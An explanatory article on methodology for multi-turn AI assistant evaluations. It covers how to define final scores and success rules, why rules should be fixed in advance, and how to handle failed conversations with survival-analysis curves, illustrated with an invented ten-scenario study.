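# Measuring turns to success and final score in multi-turn assistant evaluations with few conversations

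## What a multi-turn evaluation records

In a multi-turn evaluation, an AI assistant holds a whole conversation with a user, and evaluators record how good the outcome was and how many turns it took. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. Companies and researchers run these tests on assistants that book rides, plan routes, recommend restaurants or look up information, because people rarely put everything they want into one message.

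Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, use an example conversation to explain why single questions are too easy a test. A driver asks the assistant for a route without toll roads to Marienplatz, a square in Munich. The assistant offers a motorway route and doesn't mention tolls. The driver then asks to avoid highways as well and gets the same route again. After eight turns and several more requests, the assistant has met one of the driver's nine goals. It might well have passed if the driver had only asked it to navigate to Marienplatz.

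### The parts of the test

Such a test needs a scenario, somebody to play the user, the assistant itself, a judge and a turn cap.

The scenario is the task and user background from which a conversation starts, and it usually contains more detail than the user's opening message. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) has 2,620 problems for assistants that call outside software. In one, the user has heard about a big upcoming game and wants to know when it is. The details "NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October" are in the scenario but not in the message, so the assistant has to ask. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) specifies a persona, a topic, a starting mood and one sentence on what the user must have reached by the end. Without something like that sentence, a judge has little to grade the ending against.

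A person can play the user. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat in character for six messages a side. But people are slow and cost money, so many recent benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model playing the user. *ToolTurns* gives its simulated user the withheld details and instructs it to reveal them as the assistant asks, not all at once. Simulated users have faults too, and results can change a lot when people replace them. In *Conversational Recommender System*, Sun and Zhang (2018) tested a restaurant recommender that succeeded in 85% of simulated conversations and in 29% of those with crowdworkers.

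The assistant is the system being tested, often a finished product that the tester can interact with only by sending text and reading the replies. It may run searches or call other software many times before replying to a user's message, but these steps don't count as extra turns.

People can then grade the conversation, but evaluations usually use an automated judge, a language model that reads the transcript with a scoring guide. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ride-hailing assistants, uses a panel of three different models. Each model grades a conversation three times, and the majority of those grades is its verdict. The conversation passes only if at least two of the three models pass it. Automated judges make mistakes too, so Negi and colleagues first compared theirs with twelve human raters.

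The turn cap is the largest number of turns a conversation may have. Sun and Zhang set it at 7, and Negi and colleagues at 8 or 10. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 10 for most of its tasks. Some designs also let a conversation end before the cap. Gong and colleagues end it once the simulated user has reported its goal achieved two turns in a row.

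It helps to check what a study counts as a turn. Sun and Zhang count a user message and its reply as one turn. Older work on telephone systems often counts each utterance separately, which roughly doubles the figure for the same conversation.

### The record it leaves

The user sends a message, the assistant replies, and the judge scores the turn. The user then reads the reply and writes the next message, and the process repeats until the conversation reaches the turn cap. The judge can also wait until the conversation is over, as long as it still gives a score for each turn. The evaluation records a transcript and the scores, of which there are at most eight per conversation if the cap is eight.

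A score "after turn 5" can rate either the exchange at turn 5 alone or the state of the task at that point in the conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of chatbots in mental-health conversations, the judge rated each user message and its reply in isolation, and a separate score covered the whole conversation. The averages of the local ratings closely tracked the whole-conversation scores. Local ratings are unsuitable for measuring how soon success came, however, because a clear and courteous reply at turn 5 can earn a high mark while the user's task is far from done. That measurement requires a score for the state of the task after each turn, taking all earlier turns into account.

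Smith and colleagues point out that a single rating at the end can miss changes in an assistant's performance during the conversation, though they also hold that a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its turns. A series of running scores records both the final score and how it changed along the way.

The row gives two numbers, the final score and turns to success. The final score is the graded quality of the outcome after the last turn. Turns to success is the number of the first turn at which the conversation meets the success rule, which in the simplest case is a score at or above a fixed threshold. If the conversation never meets the rule, turns to success has no value, so averaging a column with these missing values takes some care.

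### Why one number will not do

Two conversations can end equally well after very different amounts of work for the user. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for task-oriented assistants, keeps goal completion and number of turns as separate measures for this reason. Han and colleagues went further and asked people how much the extra work matters. Their annotators saw pairs of conversations in which an assistant had successfully completed the same ride-hailing task, and picked the more efficient one. From those choices the researchers fitted a score:

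score = success × (tool discount)^(excess tool calls) × (turn discount)^(excess turns)

Success is 1 or 0, so a failed conversation scores 0 however short it was. A successful conversation's score is discounted for excess turns and tool calls, meaning those beyond the number that human support agents typically needed for the same task. Each discount is a number below 1. The fitted penalty for an extra turn was about twice the penalty for an extra tool call.

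On 80 human judgments from tasks not used to fit the score, it matched people's choices 90.6% of the time when the two conversations differed in number of turns, but did no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. The data come from one Chinese-language service, so the two-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere. The finding that users mind extra turns seems more likely to generalize.

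Turn counts alone are a misleading measure of quality. One of Sun and Zhang's comparison systems asked a single question and then recommended restaurants. It averaged 1.0 turns, the fewest in the study, but succeeded in only 2% of conversations. Another asked about everything before recommending, and succeeded in 84% of conversations with an average of 4.4 turns. Their own trained system succeeded in 85% with an average of 3.7. Huang and colleagues found that modern models also often stop asking questions before they have the information that determines the answer.

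Nor does a graded quality score stand in for success. Across the nine models that Gholami and colleagues tested, ranking by a dialogue-quality rubric and ranking by completed tasks could give very different orders. (The unit matters as well. Their best model resolved 69.6% of single requests, but the best rate for dialogues in which all three requests succeeded was 39.8%.)

### Where the pairing comes from

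The practice of comparing success with the number of turns goes back to telephone systems. In the 1990s, Danieli and Gerbino compared two train-timetable agents, one that asked callers to confirm what it had heard with a yes or no and another that included the check in its next question. The first agent completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the comparison could not show which difference mattered more.

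Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, took up exactly this case in 1997. Their framework for spoken dialogue agents treats user satisfaction as the thing to maximise, and splits what feeds it into task success and dialogue costs. Costs include the number of turns, the elapsed time and the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. The formula is

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

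where κ (kappa) measures how far the information exchanged matched what the scenario required, corrected for chance agreement, and each cᵢ is a cost. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so the users settle how much success is worth in turns.

Walker and colleagues illustrated their method with made-up data for eight users per agent, which was a small sample then and still is. The cautious agent had a higher mean κ than the brisk agent (0.83 against 0.66) but longer dialogues (49.5 utterances against 27.8). The brisk agent scored higher on the combined formula, 0.44 against −0.44. A significance test gave p < .07, and they called the difference "a trend only".

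*Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System*, a 2020 review, describes most evaluation studies in the field as following PARADISE. Many report PARADISE's two components without using its formula to combine them. Sun and Zhang, for example, listed success rate and average turns in adjacent columns.

There is some reason to prefer the plain columns, because a score that relies on satisfaction can hide whether the task got done. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, fitted the PARADISE formula to 32 dialogues in which programmers used an AI assistant to check a health-records system against privacy rules. Task success dropped out of the fitted model. The programmers rated the answers above 3 out of 4 on average, while accuracy against expert answers ran from about 0.2 to 0.5 out of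 1. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, the missing term is weak evidence that users do not care whether answers are right, and the programmers may just have been unable to tell.

### Sample, population and confidence interval

The sample is the set of conversations that someone ran. The population is the larger set the results are supposed to describe, such as every route request drivers will make next year. Nobody can run those conversations, so the sample has to represent them.

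The uncertainty of a result depends on the population it is meant to describe. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes an AI system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is unclear whether they differ on the wider set. The same applies to the scenarios in a multi-turn evaluation.

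A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains it in terms of repeated sampling. If a tester drew a fresh sample of scenarios a thousand times, ran the conversations each time, and calculated a 95% interval from each sample, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value for the population. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

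The tester has only one of those intervals and cannot know whether it contains the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% applies to the long run of intervals and not to any single one. It also applies only if the method's assumptions hold. For example, an interval computed from ten conversations accounts for chance in which ten were sampled, but not for a judge that always scores one point too high.

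People commonly misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A common one is that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

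### Ten scenarios, two assistants

Two invented assistants, A and B, each hold one conversation on each of the same ten scenarios, for twenty conversations in total. Every conversation runs to the eight-turn cap, even after it succeeds. After each turn, the judge scores the current state of the user's task from 0 to 10. A conversation succeeds if its score reaches 7 at any turn.

| Scenario | A: final score | B: final score | A: first turn at 7 or more | B: first turn at 7 or more |
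|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | never | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | never | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | never | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | never | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | never | never |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | never | never |
| All ten | mean 6.6 | mean 6.6 | 4 successes | 8 successes |

In scenario 8, which is unusual, B reached 7 at turn 7 but fell to 5 at turn 8, perhaps by undoing something it had already settled. Under the rule, this conversation is a success, although it ended one point below A's conversation on the same scenario, which is a failure. If the test had stopped at the first success, the record would show a final score of 7 and omit the later drop.

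Assistants A and B succeed at the same turns in the first four scenarios, and neither succeeds in the last two. They differ on the success rule only in scenarios 5 to 8, where B reaches 7 late and A never does.

The final scores show no such gap, with A and B both averaging 6.6. Each finishes one point ahead in four scenarios, and they tie in the other two. Yet B succeeds in eight of ten conversations and A in four.

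## Defining the final score and the success rule before the conversations are run

The tie at 6.6 and the gap of eight successes to four come from the same twenty conversations. The testers chose to take the score after turn 8 as the final score, set the success threshold at 7, and count a conversation as a success if a single turn reached that threshold. Other choices would have given different results from the same transcripts. Testers should make these choices before they see any scores, because afterwards they will know which assistant each choice favors.

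### Which score stands for the conversation

When a judge scores every turn, a tester can report the last score, the best score or the average. Alternatively, the judge can read the finished transcript and give it a single grade.

B's drop from 7 to 5 at the end of scenario 8 makes the last and best scores disagree. On last scores A wins the scenario, 6 to 5. On best scores B wins it, because its 7 is higher than anything A reached. Replacing B's 5 with a 7 would also raise B's mean from 6.6 to 6.8. (Other conversations may have peaked above their final scores too, which the table doesn't record.)

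The last score describes what the user is left with. If B made a booking at turn 7 and cancelled it by mistake at turn 8, the user has no booking. The best score suits cases where the user would have read a good answer at turn 7 and closed the window. However, an automated judge's scores vary somewhat by chance, so the highest of eight tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of turns.

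A score averaged over turns mixes quality with speed. Suppose two conversations start at 2 and end at 8, but one jumps to 8 at turn 2 and the other at turn 7. Over eight turns they average 7.25 and 3.5, though both users finish with the same result. Turns to success already measures that delay, so a tester who reports both it and the average counts the delay twice.

A little evidence suggests that measures of the whole conversation agree with users' own opinions much better than accuracy averaged over turns. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, ranked nine film recommenders by user satisfaction in 467 conversations with real people. They then compared this ranking with those produced by other measures, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. An accuracy measure averaged over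 turns scored only 0.07. The share of conversations in which the user accepted a recommendation scored 0.67, and accepted recommendations divided by number of turns scored 0.78. The comparison is a bit unfair to averaging, since the accuracy figures came from earlier work on fixed dialogues and left out one of the nine systems.

A single grade for the whole transcript also treats it as a unit, and the judge can consider problems such as a user having to repeat a request. But measuring turns to success requires running scores, so a single grade can only supplement them here. For assistants that carry out tasks, the last score is usually the best choice, and the invented study uses it.

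### Where the success line comes from

The strongest basis for a success rule is a fact that the tester can check without a judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing assistants that act through software, gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. The assistant may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a repair counts as successful only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A tester can often run such a check after every turn to find out whether the assistant succeeded and at which turn.

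These checks can be wrong too. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The testing organization METR also found tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. A success rule must therefore specify whether a score equal to the threshold counts as success.

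Many conversations leave nothing behind in a database, so a tester can instead write a yes-or-no question for each scenario and have a judge answer it. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a benchmark in which human annotators write one pass-or-fail question per task and the judge applies it only to the assistant's last response. The questions are hard to write well. The team had to revise 54 tasks after release, tightening the questions and removing cases where several responses could plausibly be correct. Anthropic suggests a good test for a question, which is whether two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict.

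The question can also cover the whole conversation. hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, notes from a practitioner who advises companies on testing, proposes asking whether the conversation achieved its intended outcome and writing down the reasons for each verdict. In one example, an assistant that collects feedback about colleagues asks a user how work on a planning document with Sarah went. The user has no feedback, and the assistant politely says that's no problem. The verdict is a fail, partly because the assistant never tried to find out why the user had nothing to say, though a judge rating manners might give the conversation a high mark.

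The remaining option is to define success by a threshold on a graded score, such as the 7 used in the invented study. This works for almost any task, and the same measurement gives both the final score and the success result, but the threshold can be arbitrary. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPDPP, a planner that chooses an assistant's next move in negotiation, tutoring and emotional support. After each turn, a language model gives several verdicts on the state of the conversation, a program converts them to numbers, and the conversation counts as a success if their average is at least a set threshold.

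*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used the same method on conversations in which an assistant tries to persuade somebody to donate to charity. The judge gives ten verdicts per turn, each scored −1 for a refusal, −0.5 for neutral, 0.1 for a positive attitude and 1 for agreeing to donate. The paper raised the success threshold from PPDPP's 0.1 to 0.6 to make the evaluation more robust. This changed what counts as success, because ten "positive" verdicts are enough to score "at least 0.1" without any agreement to donate, while scoring "more than 0.6" requires at least six "donate" verdicts.

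The grading scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Across all the items, people and models agreed most closely on 0–5 and least closely on 0–10, though the best scale differed between types of task. On open-ended material, the models' grades also shifted between scales by more than rescaling would explain, so a tester can't assume that 7 out of 10 is the same as 3.5 out of 5. The invented study uses 0–10 because it is familiar, but 0–5 would be worth trying in a pilot for a real study.

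Whatever the scale, the success threshold needs a written description that a judge can apply and a reader can disagree with. In the invented study, a 7 could mean that the user has everything the scenario requires, with only minor faults.

Anthropic also mentions success rules with several parts, such as requiring that the ticket is resolved, the tone is appropriate and the conversation takes fewer than ten turns. A study that reports turns to success should leave the turn limit out of such a rule and rely on the cap. Otherwise a slow success counts as a failure, and the two measures partly measure the same thing.

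### Touching the line or holding it

Deng and colleagues end a conversation and count it as a success the first time its score reaches the threshold, and record a failure if that hasn't happened by the eight-turn cap. This saves money and makes the turn count unambiguous, but it misses later drops in score like B's in scenario 8.

If success requires a final score of at least 7, that drop leaves B with seven successes instead of eight, while A still has four.

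The success rule can also require the score to stay at 7 or above from some turn through to the end. Turns to success is then the first turn of that stretch. In scenarios 5 to 7, B reached 7 at turn 5 or 6 and finished at 7. The table doesn't show whether its score fell below 7 in between, which would move success to a later turn.

Whether a success has to last should depend on what a real user would do. Someone who asks for a fact and gets it at turn 7 will probably leave, so what the assistant might have written at turn 8 doesn't matter. But if the assistant is changing bookings or files, its later mistakes have real effects, so the success should have to last.

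A much stricter rule counts a goal as successful only if every turn spent on it was correct and helpful. One failed turn fails the goal, even if the user rephrases the question and then gets the answer. Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Mind the Goal* to evaluate an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as expenses and leave. They split each conversation into the user's separate goals and found a goal success rate of 78% over all goals and 66% over goals that took two or more turns.

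They read the lower figure as a sign that complex conversations go wrong more often. That may be true, but the rule would produce some drop by itself. An assistant that gets 98% of turns right, with errors falling independently, would pass 96% of two-turn goals and 85% of eight-turn goals. The rule suits a team that wants to find every point where a user had to struggle. It is a poor companion to turns to success, because it gives no credit for recovering from a mistake, and recovery is a large part of what later turns are for. (In a footnote, Piskala and colleagues mention judging the final turn alone, or giving fractional credit, as alternatives.)

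The invented study's running scores also can't give a goal success rate, because a low score at turn 1 may only mean that there is still work to do. The strict rule needs a separate rating of each reply.

### Pass or fail, or a grade

Practitioners disagree about whether to rate conversations on a graded scale or only as pass or fail. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) advises teams to start with pass or fail. It argues that people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, while a forced choice is quicker and makes them work out what success is. It also argues that graded ratings need larger samples to show a difference. That is doubtful if the ratings are good, because converting a graded score to pass or fail discards information, so a study usually needs more conversations.

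Grades are useful because they show differences between failures that a pass-or-fail result hides. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. For example, a support assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Li and colleagues, in their grading-scale study, also cite earlier research in which human raters of text agreed more on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones.

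He and colleagues added a soft success rate because their success rate varied too much. The soft rate averages the final rewards without applying a threshold. On the donation task, PPDPP had a higher success rate than a small language model working without a planner (74.5% against 63.0%) but a lower soft success rate (0.635 against 0.683). PPDPP reached the threshold more often, so its successes, its failures, or both must have had lower rewards on average.

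The soft rate also involves a value judgment, because someone chose the rewards. One donation and one refusal average 0. Two conversations that end with a positive attitude but no donation average 0.1, which is higher even though the charity receives nothing. But when success is common, a graded measure may be the only one that still separates systems. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the soft rate alongside the plain one, and several versions of its system had success rates of 100%.

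Some benchmarks instead count only a perfect result as a success. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on WebShop, a simulated online store where an AI system has up to 15 steps to buy a product matching a request. The store scores the purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matches, and only 100 is a success. The largest model in the study averaged 55 but succeeded in 19% of tasks. Which of two training methods for a smaller model did better also depended on the measure, since one had the higher average score (52.6 against 49.5) and the other had the higher success rate (14.25% against 11.75%). Requiring a perfect score makes sense when someone needs a particular size of shoe, but less sense for advice or a travel plan, where a nearly right answer is still useful.

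Applied to the ten scenarios, these rules give quite different pictures of A and B:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 7 at any turn | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Final score is 7 or more | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Final score is 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean final score, no cut | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The two sides of the dispute can mostly be reconciled. To track gradual progress, hamel.dev suggests several separate yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts is in the answer. Four out of five is then a graded score in which each point stands for a specific fact. Anthropic lists scoring schemes in which a combined score has to reach a threshold to pass. Counting the checks passed, while making a few of them compulsory, such as "the refund went through", gives both sides most of what they want.

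A more detailed success measure isn't always better. When Bernard and Balog replaced their plain success rate with the share of recommendation rounds that ended in acceptance, agreement with users' satisfaction fell from 0.67 to 0.32. They suspect that errors in automatically labeling the rounds caused part of the drop. For a small study, it is sensible to record the graded score, apply the success rule to it, report both, and state beforehand which one is the main result.

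### A protocol for the invented study

The primary measure needs to be named in advance because even an honest study produces several numbers that could go in the headline. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) tested whether booking assistants do better when they ask clarifying questions, running each version five times on 1,000 test dialogues. The abstract reports that success rose by 7.8 points, from 54.5% to 62.3%, but those figures are the best of the five runs for each version. The averages, which the paper also gives, were 53.7% and 58.4%, a gain of 4.7 points. Taking the best run favors the less consistent system, and here the clarifying version's results varied more than twice as much from run to run as the other version's.

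A protocol written in advance prevents this, and also prevents testers from picking the threshold once they know the scores. It can be short. For the invented study it might read:

1. Assistants A and B each hold one conversation on each of the ten attached scenarios, twenty conversations in all. We will not add or replace scenarios after the first conversation starts.
2. Every conversation runs for eight turns, including after a success.
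3. After each turn the judge reads the conversation so far and scores the state of the user's task from 0 to 10. The final score is the score after turn 8.
4. A conversation succeeds at the first turn with a score of 7 or more. A 7 means that the user has everything the scenario requires, with only minor faults. A later drop does not cancel the success, but we will report how many successes end below 7.
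5. We exclude a conversation only if a software fault outside the assistant stops a turn from completing. We then rerun it once from turn 1 and keep both transcripts. If the rerun also breaks, we drop that scenario for both assistants. Refusals and wrong answers count as they stand.
6. The primary measure is B's final score minus A's on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. Success counts and turns to success are secondary.

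The primary measure is the final score because there are only ten pairs of conversations, and the full score keeps more information than sorting them into successes and failures. Under this protocol, the main result is a difference of zero in final score, and the count of eight successes to four is a secondary finding. A team whose users need a completed booking would have good reason to make success the primary measure, and its main result would then be the difference in successes. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before running the conversations.

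Testers can still run a few pilot conversations first, on scenarios outside the ten, to check whether the judge applies the scale as intended and whether two people agree on what deserves a 7. The results exclude these conversations. Grading faults can also turn up later, as they did with CORE-Bench. The fair remedy is to correct the grader and rescore every conversation for both assistants, including those whose scores looked fine.

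The protocol also needs a date that the testers can't alter. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework dates each registered document and preserves that version. A code repository is more convenient, but it is weaker evidence unless an outsider holds a copy, because testers can set the dates on their own entries. The registered file should contain the scenarios, the judge's full instructions, the analysis script and the exact version of every model. The judge's version matters in particular. When Gupta and Siegel switched to a newer one, the judge's agreement with human raters improved by more than five percentage points.

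Some testers keep their scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them. They can still publish the rest of the protocol, along with a cryptographic hash of the scenario file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. When they release the file later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the scenarios haven't changed. If the plan has to change partway through, the testers should add a dated amendment listing the results they had already seen, and report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one.

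## Counting turns to success when some conversations never succeed

Turns to success is undefined for six of A's ten conversations and two of B's. Anyone who reports an average has to decide how to handle them, and in the invented study that decision determines which assistant looks faster.

### What "average turns" can mean

One option is to average turns to success over only the conversations that succeeded. A succeeded at turns 2, 2, 3 and 3, which averages 2.5. B succeeded at turns 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7, which averages 4.25. By this measure, A is much faster.

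Another option is to count each failure as eight turns, the cap. A then has 10 turns from its successes and 48 from its six failures, an average of 5.8 over ten conversations. B has 34 turns from its successes and 16 from its two failures, an average of 5.0, so B is faster by this measure.

The reversal comes from averaging only over successes, which selects different scenarios for A and B. B also succeeded in scenarios 5 to 8, where A failed, and took 6.0 turns on average. B's average includes these four slow conversations, while A's leaves out its attempts at the same scenarios. If B had failed all four, its average would have dropped from 4.25 to 2.5 turns, making it look faster even though it helped fewer users.

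| How failures count | A | B | Looks faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.5 | 4.25 | A |
| Left out, using only scenarios where both succeed | 2.5 | 2.5 | neither |
| As 8 turns, the cap | 5.8 | 5.0 | B |
| As 9 turns, one more than the cap | 6.4 | 5.2 | B |

Comparing only the scenarios where both assistants succeed is fair, but it covers just the four easiest. Counting a failure as 9 instead of 8 distinguishes it from a success at turn 8. But a tester could equally well pick 12 or 20, and the choice amounts to a judgment of how bad a failure is. Counting a failure as 8 is easier to interpret, because the average is then the number of turns, out of the first eight, that a user started without having succeeded yet.

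That average still depends on the cap. With a cap of four turns, A and B would tie at 3.4 because B's late successes come after turn four. Averages from studies with different caps therefore aren't comparable.

### Both conventions in published studies

Researchers use both conventions, often under the same name. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Simulation to Strategy*, tested a sales assistant that chats with a simulated user until it has identified something the user wants, such as a restaurant. Conversations could last 20 turns, and the average covered successful ones only. With simulated teenagers the assistant succeeded 46% of the time, in 11.38 turns on average. With simulated adults it succeeded 61% of the time, in 11.61 turns. Teenagers look marginally quicker, but counting failures as 20 turns gives about 16.0 for teenagers and 14.9 for adults. (Those are upper limits,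 since the assistant could also end a conversation early by saying goodbye.)

In a second experiment in the same paper, the highest average was 18.26 turns, in a group where only 15% of conversations succeeded. The discussion of that experiment refers to both successful and unsuccessful dialogues, so its averages appear to include failures, which would make them a different quantity from the first experiment's averages.

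Research on conversational recommendation, where an assistant asks about a user's tastes and then suggests films, music or restaurants, has two standard measures. The success rate by turn T (SR@T) is the share of all conversations that have succeeded by that turn. Average turns (AT) is the mean number of turns per conversation, usually with each failure counted as the maximum number of turns allowed. *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2020) counts each failure as 15 turns. *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations* (Haque and Wang, 2022) counts each as 10, and cites six earlier papers for the same two measures.

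A little algebra connects the two conventions. If p is the success rate, then

average with failures at the cap = p × (average over successes) + (1 − p) × cap

For A this is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8. A reader who knows the success rate and one of the averages can therefore calculate the other, as long as the paper explains which average it gives.

The formula is useful when the published success rate and average number of turns disagree about which system is better. On business recommendations from the review site Yelp, Li and Lei's team compared a system that only recommends with one that also asks questions on a fixed schedule. The first succeeded more often (34.0% against 26.2%) but had the worse average (14.0 turns against 13.0). The formula explains the difference by showing that the first system's successes came at turn 12.1 on average, and the second's at turn 7.4. On the team's music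 data, every system failed in at least 83% of conversations, so all the averages fell between 13.9 and 14.9 and revealed little about speed.

Haque and Wang's results show how average turns can hide a drop in success rate when failed conversations are counted at the turn cap. They removed the part of their film recommender that adjusts its suggestions after a user rejects some. The success rate fell from 69.2% to 59.5%, but average turns only changed from 6.57 to 6.53. By the formula, the average over successes fell from about 5.0 to 4.2. The removed part had been producing extra successes, but they came so late that counting those conversations as failures at the cap hardly changed the overall average.

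Some studies count a failure at whatever length the conversation happened to have. In *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation* (2026), Pitman de Castro, Silva and colleagues tested a shopping assistant with and without a memory of the customer's preferences. Simulated customers accepted a product in 66.5% of sessions with memory and 57.9% without. Yet the version with memory averaged 3.68 turns overall against 2.09. The paper splits these figures by outcome:

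| Version | Accepted | Turns, successes | Turns, failures | Turns, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 57.9% | 1.44 | 2.98 | 2.09 |
| With memory | 66.5% | 1.71 | 7.59 | 3.68 |

Most of the gap comes from the failed conversations, which were short without memory and long with it. If every failure counted as eight turns, the version with memory would average 3.8 and the version without it 4.2, reversing the order. Whether long failures matter depends on the user, but a customer who won't get help would probably rather find out after three turns than after eight. The length of failed conversations is therefore worth reporting, but separately from turns to success, where it can make the assistant that fails more often look quicker to succeed.

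Sometimes nobody outside the project can tell which convention was used. *Knowledge Graph-enhanced Sampling for Conversational Recommendation System* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes average turns as the number needed for a successful recommendation, but its formula averages over all sessions. The paper also lists success rates at turns 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which limit what each average could be. On music recommendations, a version of the system without one component averaged 9.18 turns, but counting failures at the 15-turn cap would put that average above 10.6. A version without either of two components averaged 12.65 turns, but successful sessions alone could average at most 11.0, so neither reading fits both results.

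### The curve of conversations not yet successful

Medical researchers have the same gaps in their data when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record that each of these patients survived at least until a certain day, rather than leaving them out or making up a date of death. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such data, uses this partial information.

The same methods work for conversations, with success as the event. A's conversation on scenario 5 is censored, meaning the tester knows only that success would have taken more than eight turns, if it had come at all.

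The central tool is a curve that shows, after each turn, the share of conversations not yet successful. A tester can build it by hand:

1. At the start of a turn, count the conversations that are still running and have not yet succeeded.
2. Count how many of them succeed at that turn, and divide by the first count. Statisticians call this fraction the hazard. Here it is the probability of succeeding at this turn for a conversation that hasn't succeeded before.
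3. Subtract the hazard from 1 and multiply the curve's previous value by the result. The curve starts at 1.

With h(t) for the hazard at turn t and S(t) for the curve after turn t, that is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published this method in 1958, and its result is called the Kaplan-Meier curve. Every conversation in the invented study continues to turn 8, but for this purpose each one is counted only until it succeeds.

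| Turn | A: successes among those still trying | A: share not yet successful | B: successes among those still trying | B: share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.6 | 2 of 8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 1 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0.2 |
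| 8 | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 0 of 2 | 0.2 |

For example, B's curve is at 0.8 after turn 2. Two of the remaining eight conversations succeed at turn 3, a hazard of 0.25, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The two assistants' curves are identical up to turn 4. After that, A's stays flat while B's keeps falling.

One minus the curve is the success rate by turn T. For B, it is 40% by turn 4 and 80% by turn 8. Counting successes and dividing by ten gives the same figures because no conversation stopped before the cap. The multiplication changes the result only when some conversations stop early.

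The median is the first turn at which the curve is at or below 0.5, meaning at least half of the conversations have succeeded. For B that is turn 5. A's curve never falls below 0.6, so its median is "not reached", and a table should use those words instead of an 8 or a blank. Medians are unstable in small samples. B's curve is exactly 0.5 at turn 5, and some software would report 5.5, the midpoint between the turn counts of the fifth and sixth fastest conversations.

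Restricted mean turns is the area under the curve up to the cap. As each turn is one unit wide, this is just the sum of the curve's values before each of the eight turns:

A: 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 5.8

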